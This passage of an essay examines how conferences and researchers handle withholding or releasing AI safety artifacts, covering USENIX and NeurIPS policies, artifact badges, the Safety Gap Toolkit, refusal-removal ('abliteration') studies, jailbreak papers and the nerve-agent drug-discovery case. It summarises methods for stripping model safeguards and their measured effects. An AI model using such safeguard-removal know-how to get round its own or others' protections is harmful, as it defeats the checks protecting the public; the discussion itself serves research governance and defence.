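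The better answer to question 5 could still be wrong, but a reviewer can argue with it. A reviewer who knows of a public toolkit with similar training code could reply that withholding the team's version prevents little, and ask for its release. The training data and the checkpoint would need separate arguments.

That answer also shows which part of the headline result outsiders can check. Anyone can download the original model, run the 500 prompts through it and see whether about 4% of the answers are harmful. For the 62%, they have to trust the team or attempt a replication. The better answer to question 4 makes the same distinction between replicating and reproducing, which is unclear in the checklist.

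Even from the better answers, a reader learns why the team withheld the checkpoint but not whether anyone outside the team has examined it, because NeurIPS does not ask for that information.

### USENIX Security, where reviewers judge the reason

The USENIX Security Symposium introduced an open-science policy in 2025 and tightened it the following year. The 2026 call for papers required authors to share their artifacts at submission rather than after acceptance. In an appendix called "Open Science", authors had to list every artifact needed to evaluate the contribution, explain how reviewers could access each one, and give a reason for any that were missing. Acceptable reasons included licensing restrictions, harm connected with the people studied, and the need to keep attack methods from adversaries "before defenses are deployed".

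Under USENIX's 2026 call for artifacts, reviewers had to approve the explanation for withholding an artifact. If they disagreed with it, the authors had to submit the artifact or the paper would be dropped. Examples of material that authors might withhold on ethical grounds were interview transcripts and zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that have no fix yet. Authors who were unsure could ask the chairs beforehand.

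Authors with a good reason to withhold one artifact still had to put the rest in a public repository. If their dataset was confidential, for example, they still had to publish their source code. For sensitive items, USENIX recommended the restricted-access feature of a public archive such as Zenodo, which stores a file permanently and lets the authors control who can open it. Authors who also restricted access to harmless material lost their acceptance.

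Under these rules, the invented team would have had to give more than "safety reasons" for withholding the training code, the training data, the checkpoint and the outputs. Reviewers could have accepted its arguments for withholding some of these and rejected its arguments for others.

The phrase "before defenses are deployed" is also hard to apply to open-weight models, because no fix reaches the copies that people have already downloaded. A reviewer could conclude that the team is allowed to withhold its code forever, or that this reason for withholding does not apply because no defense will be deployed.

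For 2027, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), dated 7 July, lists "adversarial risk" among the reasons authors may be unable to share an artifact publicly. It no longer sets a time limit, which makes it easier for researchers who study open-weight models to justify withholding an artifact permanently.

USENIX asks authors to show reviewers their artifacts "if at all possible" and to mark those that will stay private. Only the committee members assigned to the paper may see them, under the same strict confidentiality as the manuscript. Authors who cannot show an artifact even to reviewers must also explain why, and USENIX gives confidentiality agreements and legal constraints as examples. An artifact's danger is a recognised reason for withholding it from the public, but not clearly one for withholding it from reviewers. As a condition of acceptance, authors must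 still publish everything that can be public.

The 2027 call does not repeat the rule that reviewers must approve the reason, but the rule may return in the separate call for artifacts, where it appeared in 2026. The symposium now strongly encourages an ethics appendix instead of requiring one, although the chairs and the program committee can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. It has also stopped taking replication papers as a category of submission, after inviting them in 2026, so researchers who try to replicate a study with withheld code have one fewer place to publish their findings.

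USENIX still refers authors to its 2026 ethics guidelines, two of which apply directly to withholding. Researchers should report a vulnerability to those responsible as soon as they discover it, unless they have strong reasons to wait, and reviewers may reject a paper if its authors neither reported promptly nor had such reasons. Authors also cannot defend a decision only by pointing to earlier papers that did the same, because circumstances change. An attack script that was new and dangerous in 2024 may add little to what is public in 2026, so a team that withholds a similar script needs a current reason.

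### Artifact evaluation and badges

In artifact evaluation, a committee separate from the paper's reviewers examines the artifacts. USENIX Security does this in two phases. The availability phase has been compulsory since the open-science policy began, and authors must pass it before they submit the final version of the paper. USENIX's *Submission instructions* describe the procedure for 2026. The committee checks that authors have posted what they promised in the Open Science appendix and that it is in a permanent archive, which rules out personal websites and GitHub. Authors who pass put an "Artifacts Available" badge on the paper, and those who fail lose their acceptance.

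In the optional phase, the committee tests whether the artifacts work. Authors write a short guide that lists the paper's main claims and explains how to reproduce each one. At least two committee members then try the artifact, and for about four weeks they can exchange anonymous messages with the authors to sort out problems. An artifact can earn two more badges in this phase: "Artifacts Functional" if it is complete, documented and usable, and "Results Reproduced" if the evaluators also get the results claimed in the paper. *Accepted Artifacts*, a list from IEEE S&P, another leading security conference, uses much the same three definitions.

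The top badge certifies that evaluators reproduced the results using the authors' artifacts, often with the authors' help. It is good evidence that there are no missing files, bugs that stop the program or numbers that don't match the paper. It is weaker evidence that there are no mistakes built into the artifacts. If many of the invented team's test prompts closely resembled its training examples, or if its judge mistook harmless answers for harmful ones, the evaluators would still get 62% and could award the badge.

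In 2025, the first year of compulsory sharing, only a minority of the available artifacts earned the top badge. An online tally of evaluated artifacts, *USENIX Security*, gives these figures for the years around the change of policy:

| Year | Available | Functional | Reproduced | Reproduced as a share of available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 142 | 126 | 99 | 70% |
| 2025 | 394 | 204 | 150 | 38% |

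After sharing became compulsory, the number of available artifacts almost tripled while the number with reproduced results rose by half, so the share reproduced fell from 70% to 38%. This does not mean that research got worse, because the authors who took part in 2024 were volunteers who probably had confidence in their code, while the 2025 total also included many who did only what the rules required. The figures do suggest that code is often made public without any evaluator having successfully run it.

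USENIX also lets authors apply for the Functional and Reproduced badges if they cannot make an artifact public, and this option matters more for safety research. Evaluators must treat everything they receive as confidential and keep no part of it afterwards. Authors can also give evaluators remote access to a machine that the authors control, which avoids handing over a copy. If an artifact is destructive by design, authors must flag it clearly so that the committee can take precautions before running it.

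The invented team could use this procedure to have two people from outside the project run the modified checkpoint and confirm the 62%, without releasing it. Readers still could not test the result themselves, but they would no longer depend on the team's word alone. However, the check would come too late to affect the decision on the paper, because the optional phase begins after the final version is due.

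USENIX Security is unusually strict even among security conferences. IEEE S&P only "strongly" encouraged authors whose papers were accepted in 2026 to share their artifacts for evaluation.

### Other machine-learning conferences

Most machine-learning conferences have policies closer to those of NeurIPS than to those of USENIX Security. ICLR and ICML are the other two large general conferences in the field. ACL Rolling Review handles reviewing for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language technology. Its checklist is largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. The NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track, which is for papers about tests and data, has stricter rules than the main track.

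| Venue | Default | Accepted reasons for withholding | Who judges | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | Encourages code; recommends a statement on reproducibility | The guidelines list none and require none | Reviewers, who need not look at the code | None specifically for missing code |
| ICML 2026 | Encourages code | The instructions list none | Reviewers and chairs, who take the availability of code into account | A weaker case for acceptance |
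| ACL Rolling Review | Asks about risks, settings and documentation, but never directly whether authors released their code | Any proper justification for a "no" | Reviewers | Rejection without review for systematically missing answers, but none for a "no" |
| NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets 2026 | Requires new datasets, and also code if the main contribution is a reusable tool or benchmark | Gated access for the public good; a private portion of a test set | Reviewers and organisers | Rejection without review, or later removal from the proceedings |

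ICML's instructions make no exception for dangerous material, so missing code can count against a paper even when the authors have a good reason to withhold it. ICML also requires a statement on the paper's broader impact. Authors who see nothing to highlight may say so in a stock sentence, but the conference warns that this sentence will be visible if someone later flags the paper for ethics review. As at NeurIPS, ethics reviewers only comment, and program chairs can reject a paper in extreme cases.

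Authors who submit through ACL Rolling Review can complete its checklist without stating that they kept their code private. They must discuss potential risks or explain why they have not, and the suggested mitigations include gated release. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that the answers would appear with accepted papers from that year's EMNLP conference onwards, and warned that misleading answers can lead to rejection without review.

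The Evaluations and Datasets track is the hardest of the four for a safety team, since a collection of harmful test prompts counts as a dataset. NeurIPS (2026) allows gated access to data only if the public good requires it, as with sensitive medical records. The access procedure must also be well established, open to a large section of the public, quick, and certain to last for many years. A plan to email the prompts to trusted colleagues would not qualify. The conference checks these points and can reject a paper that misuses the exception.

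Authors can keep part of a test set private so that developers don't train their models on it, but the public part must then be the paper's main contribution. They can give reviewers a private link to the dataset, but must make the dataset public by the deadline for final versions.

The rules for code on this track are harder to interpret. NeurIPS does not require code for an analytical or empirical paper that introduces no reusable tool, if the text is detailed enough to review. But the same call for papers requires the code for all accepted papers to be public by the final deadline. A team that wants to withhold code would be wise to ask the chairs which rule applies, or to submit to the main track.

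Showing code to reviewers can lead to its publication. ICLR makes all submissions public, including rejected and withdrawn ones, along with any code that authors upload as supplementary material or link to in the paper. Authors who want only reviewers and area chairs to see their code must wait for the discussion period and post an anonymous link in a restricted comment. ICML publishes the original supplementary material of every accepted paper. If the invented team included its training code in that material to reassure reviewers, ICML would publish the code upon accepting the paper.

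## The case for publishing everything

Most conferences let a safety team keep its code private if it gives a reason. Advocates of open science, including EleutherAI and Ai2, think such reasons are seldom good enough. EleutherAI is a non-profit that trains and publishes language models, and Ai2 is a research institute that publishes its models along with their training data and code. Both have argued mainly for releasing models. Their arguments also apply to attack code, harmful prompts and modified checkpoints, though not equally well.

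### Evidence that others can examine

Governments and developers use safety research to decide which models people may download, and advocates argue that outsiders should be able to check that research. In *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), Ai2 argues that researchers need a model's data, code, checkpoints and evaluations to assess claims about its safety, and that a developer's assurances are no substitute. For example, researchers at Arb Research and several universities used the training data and intermediate checkpoints of Ai2's model Olmo 3 to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make progress look larger than it is. They could hardly have found the copies from the weights alone.

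The blogger 1a3orn applied this argument to policy in *Propaganda or Science*, after reading every source on biological risk that a policy paper on open models had cited. The best evidence was statements by Anthropic, based on data that nobody outside the company could see. The rest traced back to a single experiment, which had no control group and so could not show whether people did better with a language model than without one. Commenters objected that the policy paper had asked developers to assess the risks and keep a model closed if the risks outweighed the benefits, and had not called existing models too risky.

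In the discussion under *Propaganda or Science*, an employee of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio explained that people in the field often hold evidence they consider too dangerous to share. The employee admitted that someone who misreads such evidence "is still wrong", and outsiders cannot then correct the mistake. Another participant did not demand the dangerous details, but replied that an organisation seeking laws on the basis of secret information should make the reasoning it does publish easy to falsify, and should pay people who disagree with it to work on the question together.

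Withholding code can also hide weak work. When a team withholds its code "for safety reasons", readers can't tell whether its results come from a powerful attack or a bug in the scoring script. This can happen even if the team is honest, because it may not know about the bug either.

Public artifacts let other people find mistakes. WMDP-Bio, a widely used public test of biological knowledge related to weapons, offers four answers per question, so random guessing should score 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers could discover this only because they had the questions.

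*TamperBench* also depended on published artifacts. It tested the released weights of five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had modified to withstand harmful retraining. All five, like the other 16 models in the study, failed badly against at least one attack while keeping most of their general ability. If those researchers had kept the weights private, the testers would have had to rebuild the defences, and the researchers could have blamed the rebuilding for any failure. It is harder to say whether studies that withhold artifacts contain more errors than open ones, because outsiders can't inspect what was withheld.

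### Tools for defenders

Attackers have a strong motive to turn a newly published weakness into a working tool, while defenders are usually busy with other work. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) apply this argument from computer security to language models in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*. They think researchers with few resources can help each other by publishing code "where appropriate".

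Supporters of full publication also cite a report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. This figure could equally support caution, because it suggests that publication prompts attackers to act quickly, and defenders can't patch the copies of an open-weight model already in circulation. The developers of the next model gain most from published attack code, because they can use it to test a safeguard before relying on it.

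FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, published the Safety Gap Toolkit for such tests. As Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, it strips a model's safeguards, using methods that other researchers had already published, and measures the model before and after. For each version it multiplies two rates:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on test questions × compliance with dangerous requests

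The safety gap is the difference between the two results. In the Llama-3 family, accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model, and removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy. But compliance with dangerous requests rose from under 5% for most of the original models to up to 95% for the models without safeguards.

At 95% compliance, the smallest model would score 0.55 × 0.95, or about 0.52, and the largest about 0.81. Most of the original models stayed below 0.05 regardless of size. The safety gap therefore widens as models grow, and a developer who tests only the safeguarded version will miss this. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in the Qwen-2.5 family, but they tested no others.

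The product is a rough estimate. WMDP questions are mostly harmless, and a model that answers them correctly may still fail at a dangerous practical task. Choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so part of the smallest model's 55% may not reflect knowledge.

The FAR.AI team's blog post, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), gives four reasons for building the toolkit: to demonstrate how fragile current safeguards are, to motivate stronger ones, to track the safety gap as models grow, and to keep safeguard removal and measurement consistent by combining them in one system. The team compares the toolkit to AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image-recognition systems, which it credits with speeding up work on defences in that field. Other researchers have already reused the toolkit's test in *TamperBench*, as one of four measures of safety.

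### What secrecy protects when the model is public

Anyone can download an open-weight model and try to modify it, so withholding one team's script may offer little protection. EleutherAI made an early version of this argument about GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI described in a 2020 paper without releasing the weights. In *Why Release a Large Language Model*, EleutherAI estimated that more than 99% of the damage was done when the paper appeared, because well-funded groups could then see how simple such a model was to build and make their own. "Security through obscurity is not security," EleutherAI wrote. By the same logic, capable attackers learn the most useful thing from a paper's report that a safeguard fails, even if the code is withheld.

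EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, but gave no calculation for that estimate. If it is right, withholding a tool from everyone else achieves little, because the worst actors can make their own. But if ready-made tools turn amateurs into serious threats, withholding them could prevent a good deal of harm. Two students rebuilt GPT-2 about six months after OpenAI announced it, which supports EleutherAI's point that capable groups can make their own tools but doesn't show what amateurs would have done.

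Kyle O'Brien, joint lead author of *Deep Ignorance* (2025), has become more worried about what attackers can gain from models. The paper suggested that a model with a search tool would offer attackers little help, since they could search for themselves. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), O'Brien writes that this view relied too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025. By autumn 2026 O'Brien, who can program, was getting "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that ran experiments around the clock. If attackers get similar help, it is less reassuring than it was that the underlying facts are public.

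Advocates also argue that a release adds little marginal risk when similar methods are already public. *REPRO* (2026) describes a system that automatically searches for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The paper released the system's source code, library of strategies, starting prompts and judge settings, but mostly replaced the harmful goals in its examples with placeholders. It justified the release partly by arguing that manual testing and simpler automated methods were already widely available. This argument weakens the more a new method outperforms existing ones, and better performance is usually why researchers publish a new method.

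### Who can manage without the code

When attack code is withheld, a large laboratory can assign engineers to rebuild it, which a doctoral student often can't do. Ai2 says that universities, non-profit institutes and smaller laboratories rely on open artifacts because they cannot recreate them from scratch, and warns that without these artifacts a few companies could set the field's direction. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the US Senate that independent researchers founded the group in 2020 because they felt that keeping technologies like GPT-3 unreleased was stifling research, including research on the technologies' limitations and biases.

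Companies also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to safety. In a blog post about its filtering study, EleutherAI points out that private firms hide their training details because of competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. A firm that also cites safety may be sincere, but outsiders can't easily tell which reason was decisive.

Having to rebuild withheld code deters students, but it also deters unskilled people who would misuse it. The weight given to the students' loss should therefore depend on how much harm those people could do with the code.

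### Deep Ignorance and what its authors released

*Deep Ignorance*, a study by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, shows how open safety research can be. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model trained without text about dangerous biology would be harder to retrain for harm. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on the unfiltered text. For the others, a filter first searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. It either removed these documents or passed them to a small classifier to decide which to keep.

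The team measured proxy knowledge, meaning facts related to biological threats but not dangerous in themselves. It left out WMDP-Bio questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. In a harder version of the test, the model judged each answer separately instead of comparing all four. The table gives the scores of the unfiltered model and of the two filtered models that the team studied most closely:

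| Filtering | Biology, answers compared | Biology, answers judged separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 36% | 56% |
| Word list throughout | 35% | 24% | 56% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34% | 27% | 58% |

On the harder test, filtering lowered the models' scores to about the level of random guessing, with little or no loss of general ability. All other training settings were the same, so the team could attribute the differences to the filter.

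The team then retrained the filtered models on biology papers to see whether they would learn the missing knowledge. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the models had learned some of it but still scored below the original unfiltered model. Safeguards that developers add after main training had generally failed within a few hundred steps, so filtering improved resistance to retraining more than tenfold.

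O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is still not a large number in absolute terms, and they expect attackers to have more trouble finding good data. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. They also studied only small models with weak general abilities, and a better attack might succeed where theirs failed.

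The release was unusually complete. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the download page for the baseline model, lists 18 models and links to the code. It offers 101 checkpoints for models from the main training stage and 11 for those from the final stage, so researchers can track how filtering affected learning. The paper also links to the training text. The 18 models do not include any copy that the team retrained on the biology papers.

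The team did withhold what it calls "our dataset of filtered pretraining data", out of caution. If this means the documents that the filter removed, publishing it would have put a large amount of sensitive biology in one place. The papers used for the retraining came from the WMDP project, which shares them only with people who register or apply. Reproducing the resistance figures therefore requires access to those papers, even though the models and code are public.

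EleutherAI says it could be "relatively transparent" because the study dealt only with proxy knowledge. It invited others to look for situations in which filtering fails. O'Brien has since worried that the paper painted "a too rosy picture", because attackers can still retrain a filtered model or put the missing information in the prompt. The paper had reported both problems, so O'Brien's regret is about its emphasis. Readers can use the published artifacts to check the numbers and still draw too hopeful a conclusion from them.

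### Where advocates draw the line

Publishing evaluation code is much easier to defend than publishing a model already modified for harm, which a misuser can run as it is. Publishing harmful training data is similarly hard to defend if finding good data is the hardest part for attackers, as O'Brien and colleagues expect.

Most advocates accept some version of this line. Dombrowski and colleagues released 1,111 dangerous questions about biology, chemistry and hacking but withheld the answers. An ideal test would pair realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and they thought publishing one could create serious security risks. Yet their toolkit includes working code for removing safeguards and a small training set of harmful requests with answers. They were cautious mainly about detailed answers on weapons and hacking.

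EleutherAI also said in its early post on GPT-3 that it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a system might do. Thinking Machines, an AI company that wants to find a safe way to open the weights of powerful models, writes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that "releasing weights indiscriminately is not a safe path forward". Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* argues more confidently that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, but it also acknowledges that malicious people can abuse open models.

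*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests how well models resist attempts to get around their safeguards, rejects complete openness as the default. It suggests public reports could contain overall results, scoring methods, broad types of attack and sanitised examples. For anything further, it recommends asking whether the release would substantially reduce the effort, expertise or resources an attacker needs. The Safety Gap Toolkit is hard to judge by that test because its methods were already public, but FAR.AI made them easier to use.

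Following FAR.AI's example, the hypothetical team would publish its training code if similar code was already available, and would keep private any answers containing usable instructions. Neither FAR.AI nor EleutherAI sets a precedent for releasing the team's modified checkpoint. FAR.AI does not announce the release of any models with their safeguards removed in its paper, although anyone with the toolkit and enough computing power can make one.

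## The case for withholding what makes misuse easier

Researchers who withhold artifacts from a safety study usually still publish its finding. They leave out whatever would save a misuser the most work, and accept that a few capable people will be able to misuse the research anyway. FAR.AI and EleutherAI also withheld some material, so the disagreement is mostly about how much to withhold and what to do when the danger is uncertain.

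### Publication cannot be undone

A team can't take back attack code after publishing it, because others will have copied it. Withholding the code lets the team publish it later if similar code has appeared elsewhere or the danger turns out to be small, though other researchers have to do without it in the meantime.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the release of open weights irreversible for the same reason. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that open-weight models need a different margin of safety because developers have few protections left to apply after release. A university that publishes a modified checkpoint also has few protections left to apply.

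On its own, this argument would justify withholding almost anything, because almost any tool could turn out to be harmful later. Withholding a particular artifact also requires some reason to think it would help someone do harm.

### Who a ready-made tool helps

Supporters of withholding can accept EleutherAI's argument that the most dangerous actors can build their own tools, because withholding is mainly meant to hinder everyone else. Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, distinguish three groups who might misuse chemical models: laypeople, committed individuals or small groups with some knowledge and equipment, and states. Their example of a small group is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. They expect states to get around technical restrictions by rebuilding the data and models, so they aim only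 to hinder the other two groups.

Published code saves these two groups some of the work of rebuilding an attack from the paper, and a modified checkpoint lets them skip that work entirely.

Many people download models that others have modified. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, found 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The uncensored models averaged 15,461 downloads each, about 179 million in total. One person can download many models, and download counts don't measure what the models are used for, but evidently far more people use these models than make them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 Hugging Face repositories connected with the removal of safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original modified models and 8,164 held compressed copies.

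These numbers also weaken the case for withholding one more checkpoint, since someone who wants to misuse one already has thousands to choose from. Withholding matters most when a new checkpoint is more capable than the public ones, or when nobody has yet published a modified version of that model.

### Why "report, fix, then publish" breaks down

Software security has an established way of publishing dangerous findings, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor, gives the vendor time to fix it, and then publishes the details. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) describes a 30-year history of such practices, and US civilian government agencies must now have a disclosure policy. Lent and colleagues advise language technology researchers to contact those affected 60 to 90 days before publication. They cite as a success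 a case involving a hosted model, in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported a vulnerability to OpenAI and published their paper after the company had mitigated the risk.

A fix to an open-weight model doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded, however long the researcher waits to release code. Lent and colleagues explain that some flaws would take prohibitively expensive retraining to remove, so the developer may not have a fix to offer. When researchers found child abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset, its makers took it offline, but developers who had already trained models on it had to choose between retraining them and accepting the risk.

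It can also be hard to tell whether a developer has fixed a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that models behave probabilistically and do not have distinct exploited and non-exploited states. A model might refuse a request 99 times and comply the next time, so the researcher and the developer can disagree about whether the flaw is still there.

The researcher may have to warn many parties. Casper and colleagues list the rapid spread of model flaws as a particular risk of open weights. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would pass each report to everyone who subscribes to the relevant tag. Meta, for example, would receive reports about Llama 3.3. Without such centres, a team that tests dozens of models has to find and contact each developer itself.

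Machine-learning researchers have mostly not adopted coordinated disclosure, the security custom of telling the vendor first. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) predicted that this custom would almost certainly conflict with the norms of other communities. Lent and colleagues later examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published from 2019 to 2024, and none reported coordinated disclosure. Many of these papers studied old models or ones their authors had trained themselves, so there was often little to disclose.

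Early warning still helps the developer with its next release, and it lets hosting companies add filters and users switch to another model. But if no fix is coming, waiting will not make the attack code safe to publish. Security researchers face a similar problem when a manufacturer has gone out of business, and they sometimes report the flaw only to an emergency response team or a trusted group. Because delay alone does little for an open-weight model, authors have to decide which artifacts to publish at all.

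### Publishing the finding without the tool

Authors can decide separately whether to release the method, the code, the data and any checkpoints. *ADVERSA* (2026), *JailBound* (2026) and *The Trojan Example* (2025) all study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, but they differ in what they release.

| Study | Published or promised | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| *ADVERSA* | Results and general types of attack | Exact prompts that worked; descriptions of two test objectives |
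| *JailBound* | Code and aggregate results | Attack records, generated prompts and checkpoints |
| *The Trojan Example* | Attack templates and evaluation code | Explicit harmful content, such as working malware |

*ADVERSA* reports which kinds of pretext worked against hosted models from three companies, but its author withheld the exact wording because it could help attackers without a matching benefit to research. The author also did not notify vendors, reasoning that these kinds of attack were already well known. *The Trojan Example* uses much the same premise to justify publishing its templates, arguing that attackers probably use similar tactics already and that defenders need to see them.

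Readers need the attack code less for a finding that a safeguard can fail than for a comparison between attacks. A claim that one attack succeeds 10 percentage points more often than another depends on the exact prompts and scoring.

Withholding the sensitive part of a dataset can also fail to protect it. Campbell and colleagues found that models trained without that part could still extrapolate to it from the rest. A chemist who publishes toxicity data without the most toxic molecules may still enable others to predict which molecules those are. The team proposes adding random errors to the sensitive entries instead. Its experiment on real molecules measured how readily they dissolve in fat, so the method still needs testing on toxicity.

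Withholding a whole result is much harder to justify. If the invented university team said nothing, hospitals and regulators would keep relying on a safeguard that fails. Lent and colleagues advise authors who consider their code too dangerous to ask whether they should publish the finding at all. For most safeguards they probably should, because the people who depend on them need to know, and the finding alone gives an unskilled attacker little help.

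### The release policy of *Willing but Unable*

*Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026), a study of code-writing models, shows how this reasoning works for individual artifacts. The team wanted better training data for software that detects security flaws, because 20 to 71% of the labels in existing collections are wrong. They started with safe programs and asked a model to add one known flaw, SQL injection, which lets an outsider insert commands into a database. Models often refused, so the team compared three open-weight Qwen models with copies whose refusals it had removed.

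It ran each version three times on 70 programs, 20 long and 50 short. The table lists the rates for long programs first.

| Model size | Refusals, original | Flaw added, original | Flaw added, modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0% / 7% | 32% / 50% | 25% / 48% |
| 7 billion | 73% / 5% | 22% / 94% | 90% / 89% |
| 14 billion | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 88% / 97% |

Removing refusals got the largest model to do a task it was already capable of, but did not make the smallest model any better at that task. The study covered one flaw, one programming language and one model family.

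Carleo and colleagues explain their release policy in four parts. Under research benefit, they name the people who need accurate examples of flawed code, such as developers of detection tools. They rate the misuse risk as moderate. They acknowledge that the technique for removing refusals and the tools for it are publicly available, and write that anyone able to use the technique does not need their paper. Under release controls, they list what they share and what they withhold. Under scope, they limit their conclusions to SQL injection in Python and say that anyone extending the work to other flaws should reassess the risk before releasing anything.

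The team published its aggregate measurements and evaluation software, including the programs that detect refusals and score the results. It withheld the modified checkpoints, the scripts adapted to these models and the flawed programs the models had written. It plans to share the checkpoints with approved academics.

If the technique is public, withholding the scripts probably achieves little. People who can use the public tools could adapt them, and anyone who can't would struggle with the scripts as well.

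The case for withholding the flawed programs is also weak. The two public collections that supplied the safe programs already include a flawed version of each. Someone intent on misuse would gain little from more examples of a mistake that introductory textbooks explain, but other researchers could use the flawed programs to check the team's scoring.

The checkpoints are different because they would help people who can't use the technique themselves. The team ran all its models on a laptop without a dedicated graphics processor, so users wouldn't need special equipment. The results in the table support withholding some checkpoints more than others. The smallest model rarely refused before modification, and modifying it made no clear difference. The middle one added the flaw to 94% of short programs even before it was modified. Only the largest went from complete refusal to near-complete success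 on both kinds of program.

The checkpoints may be more dangerous than the policy implies. Carleo and colleagues assessed the risk of SQL injection, but they also required each modified model to refuse at most 5% of a separate set of harmful prompts, so the checkpoints would probably comply with many other harmful requests. This is a better reason to withhold them than the one the paper gives, unless equally capable modified models are already public.

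*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) starts from a similar premise but adopts nearly the opposite policy. "Abliteration" is slang for removing a model's refusals. The paper studied ten models and released most of its modified versions because other people had already published modified versions of nine of the ten. It put its versions of the tenth model behind an access form that approves everyone automatically, and withheld those of another because the licence might forbid sharing them. It checked for existing checkpoints, which is more relevant to this decision than whether the technique is public. However, it did not test how well the existing versions worked for four of the nine models, and it says its argument rests on their availability, not on equal effectiveness. If its own versions work better, releasing them could still add to the risk.

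### Drug-discovery software and nerve agents

The best-known precedent comes from chemistry. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company that uses AI to search for new drugs, was invited to a Swiss arms-control conference to speak about how others might misuse such software. Its scientists had never considered this. For the talk, they set their software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and in less than six hours it generated 40,000. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic than VX.

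Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. They withheld details of their approach from readers but made them available during peer review. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that the Swiss laboratory behind the conference approved the paper before submission. The editor and reviewers then removed more details than the authors had, and publication took five months. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the scientists also chose not to narrow down the list of molecules or make any of them.

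Policymakers responded without seeing the withheld details. The authors briefed the White House science office, and Ekins lists talks to arms-control bodies and a phone call from the FBI. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the authors recommended a reporting hotline, more ethics training, and offering models through a controlled online service, with code and data available on request.

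Critics didn't need the details to make their case either. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) agreed that such software was easy to misuse but thought the authors had not shown a realistic danger, because a weapon must be practical to make, store and deliver, and existing nerve agents are already lethal enough. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, Kosal added that an untested chemical is harder to make and handle than a known one.

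These objections concern how much danger follows from the finding, which readers could debate using the published paper. As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* observes, the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software, not that the new molecules were toxic. Readers would have needed more detail to judge the toxicity predictions properly. The benefit of publishing even the finding alone is also uncertain. Von Csefalvay argued that people in the field already knew such software could be misused, and that the paper told everyone else. Ekins later asked whether the work should have happened at all.

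### When authors judge their own case

Authors who withhold code usually decide for themselves that it is dangerous, and they can benefit from saying so. After the nerve-agent paper, Ekins received invitations from governments, worldwide press coverage and business ideas from companies. Others could see that a frightening result attracts attention, though this doesn't mean that the authors exaggerated. Von Csefalvay feared that alarming headlines would lead to rules that hinder research without making anyone safer.

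In published work on language-model security, however, authors more often say too little about danger than too much. Lent and colleagues found no discussion of ethics in 41 of the 80 papers they examined, and only 37% mentioned possible misuse. Some authors said their work carried no risk. Most of these papers studied weaker models than today's, so the balance may have changed. Carleo and colleagues withheld their checkpoints, though they did not present their technique as new or unusually dangerous.

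A conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone else examine the artifact, but not to publish it, since a team that releases a dangerous checkpoint to prove it is dangerous has already done the harm. The nerve-agent paper shows that outsiders can be more cautious than authors, because its editor and reviewers cut material that the authors had been willing to print. *The Trojan Example* gave its reviewers all the artifacts, including harmful outputs, and promised to redact the public version once the paper was accepted. This works only if nobody else can open the reviewers' copy.

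*When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, responds to the nerve-agent paper by arguing that good intentions and better training are not enough to govern such research. Authors can make outside scrutiny easier by giving reasons that others can test. *JailBound* calls its withheld attack records "sensitive", which is as hard to dispute as the invented team's "safety reasons". If authors instead state that nobody has published a comparable checkpoint, a reviewer can search for one.

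## The case for controlled access and narrower claims

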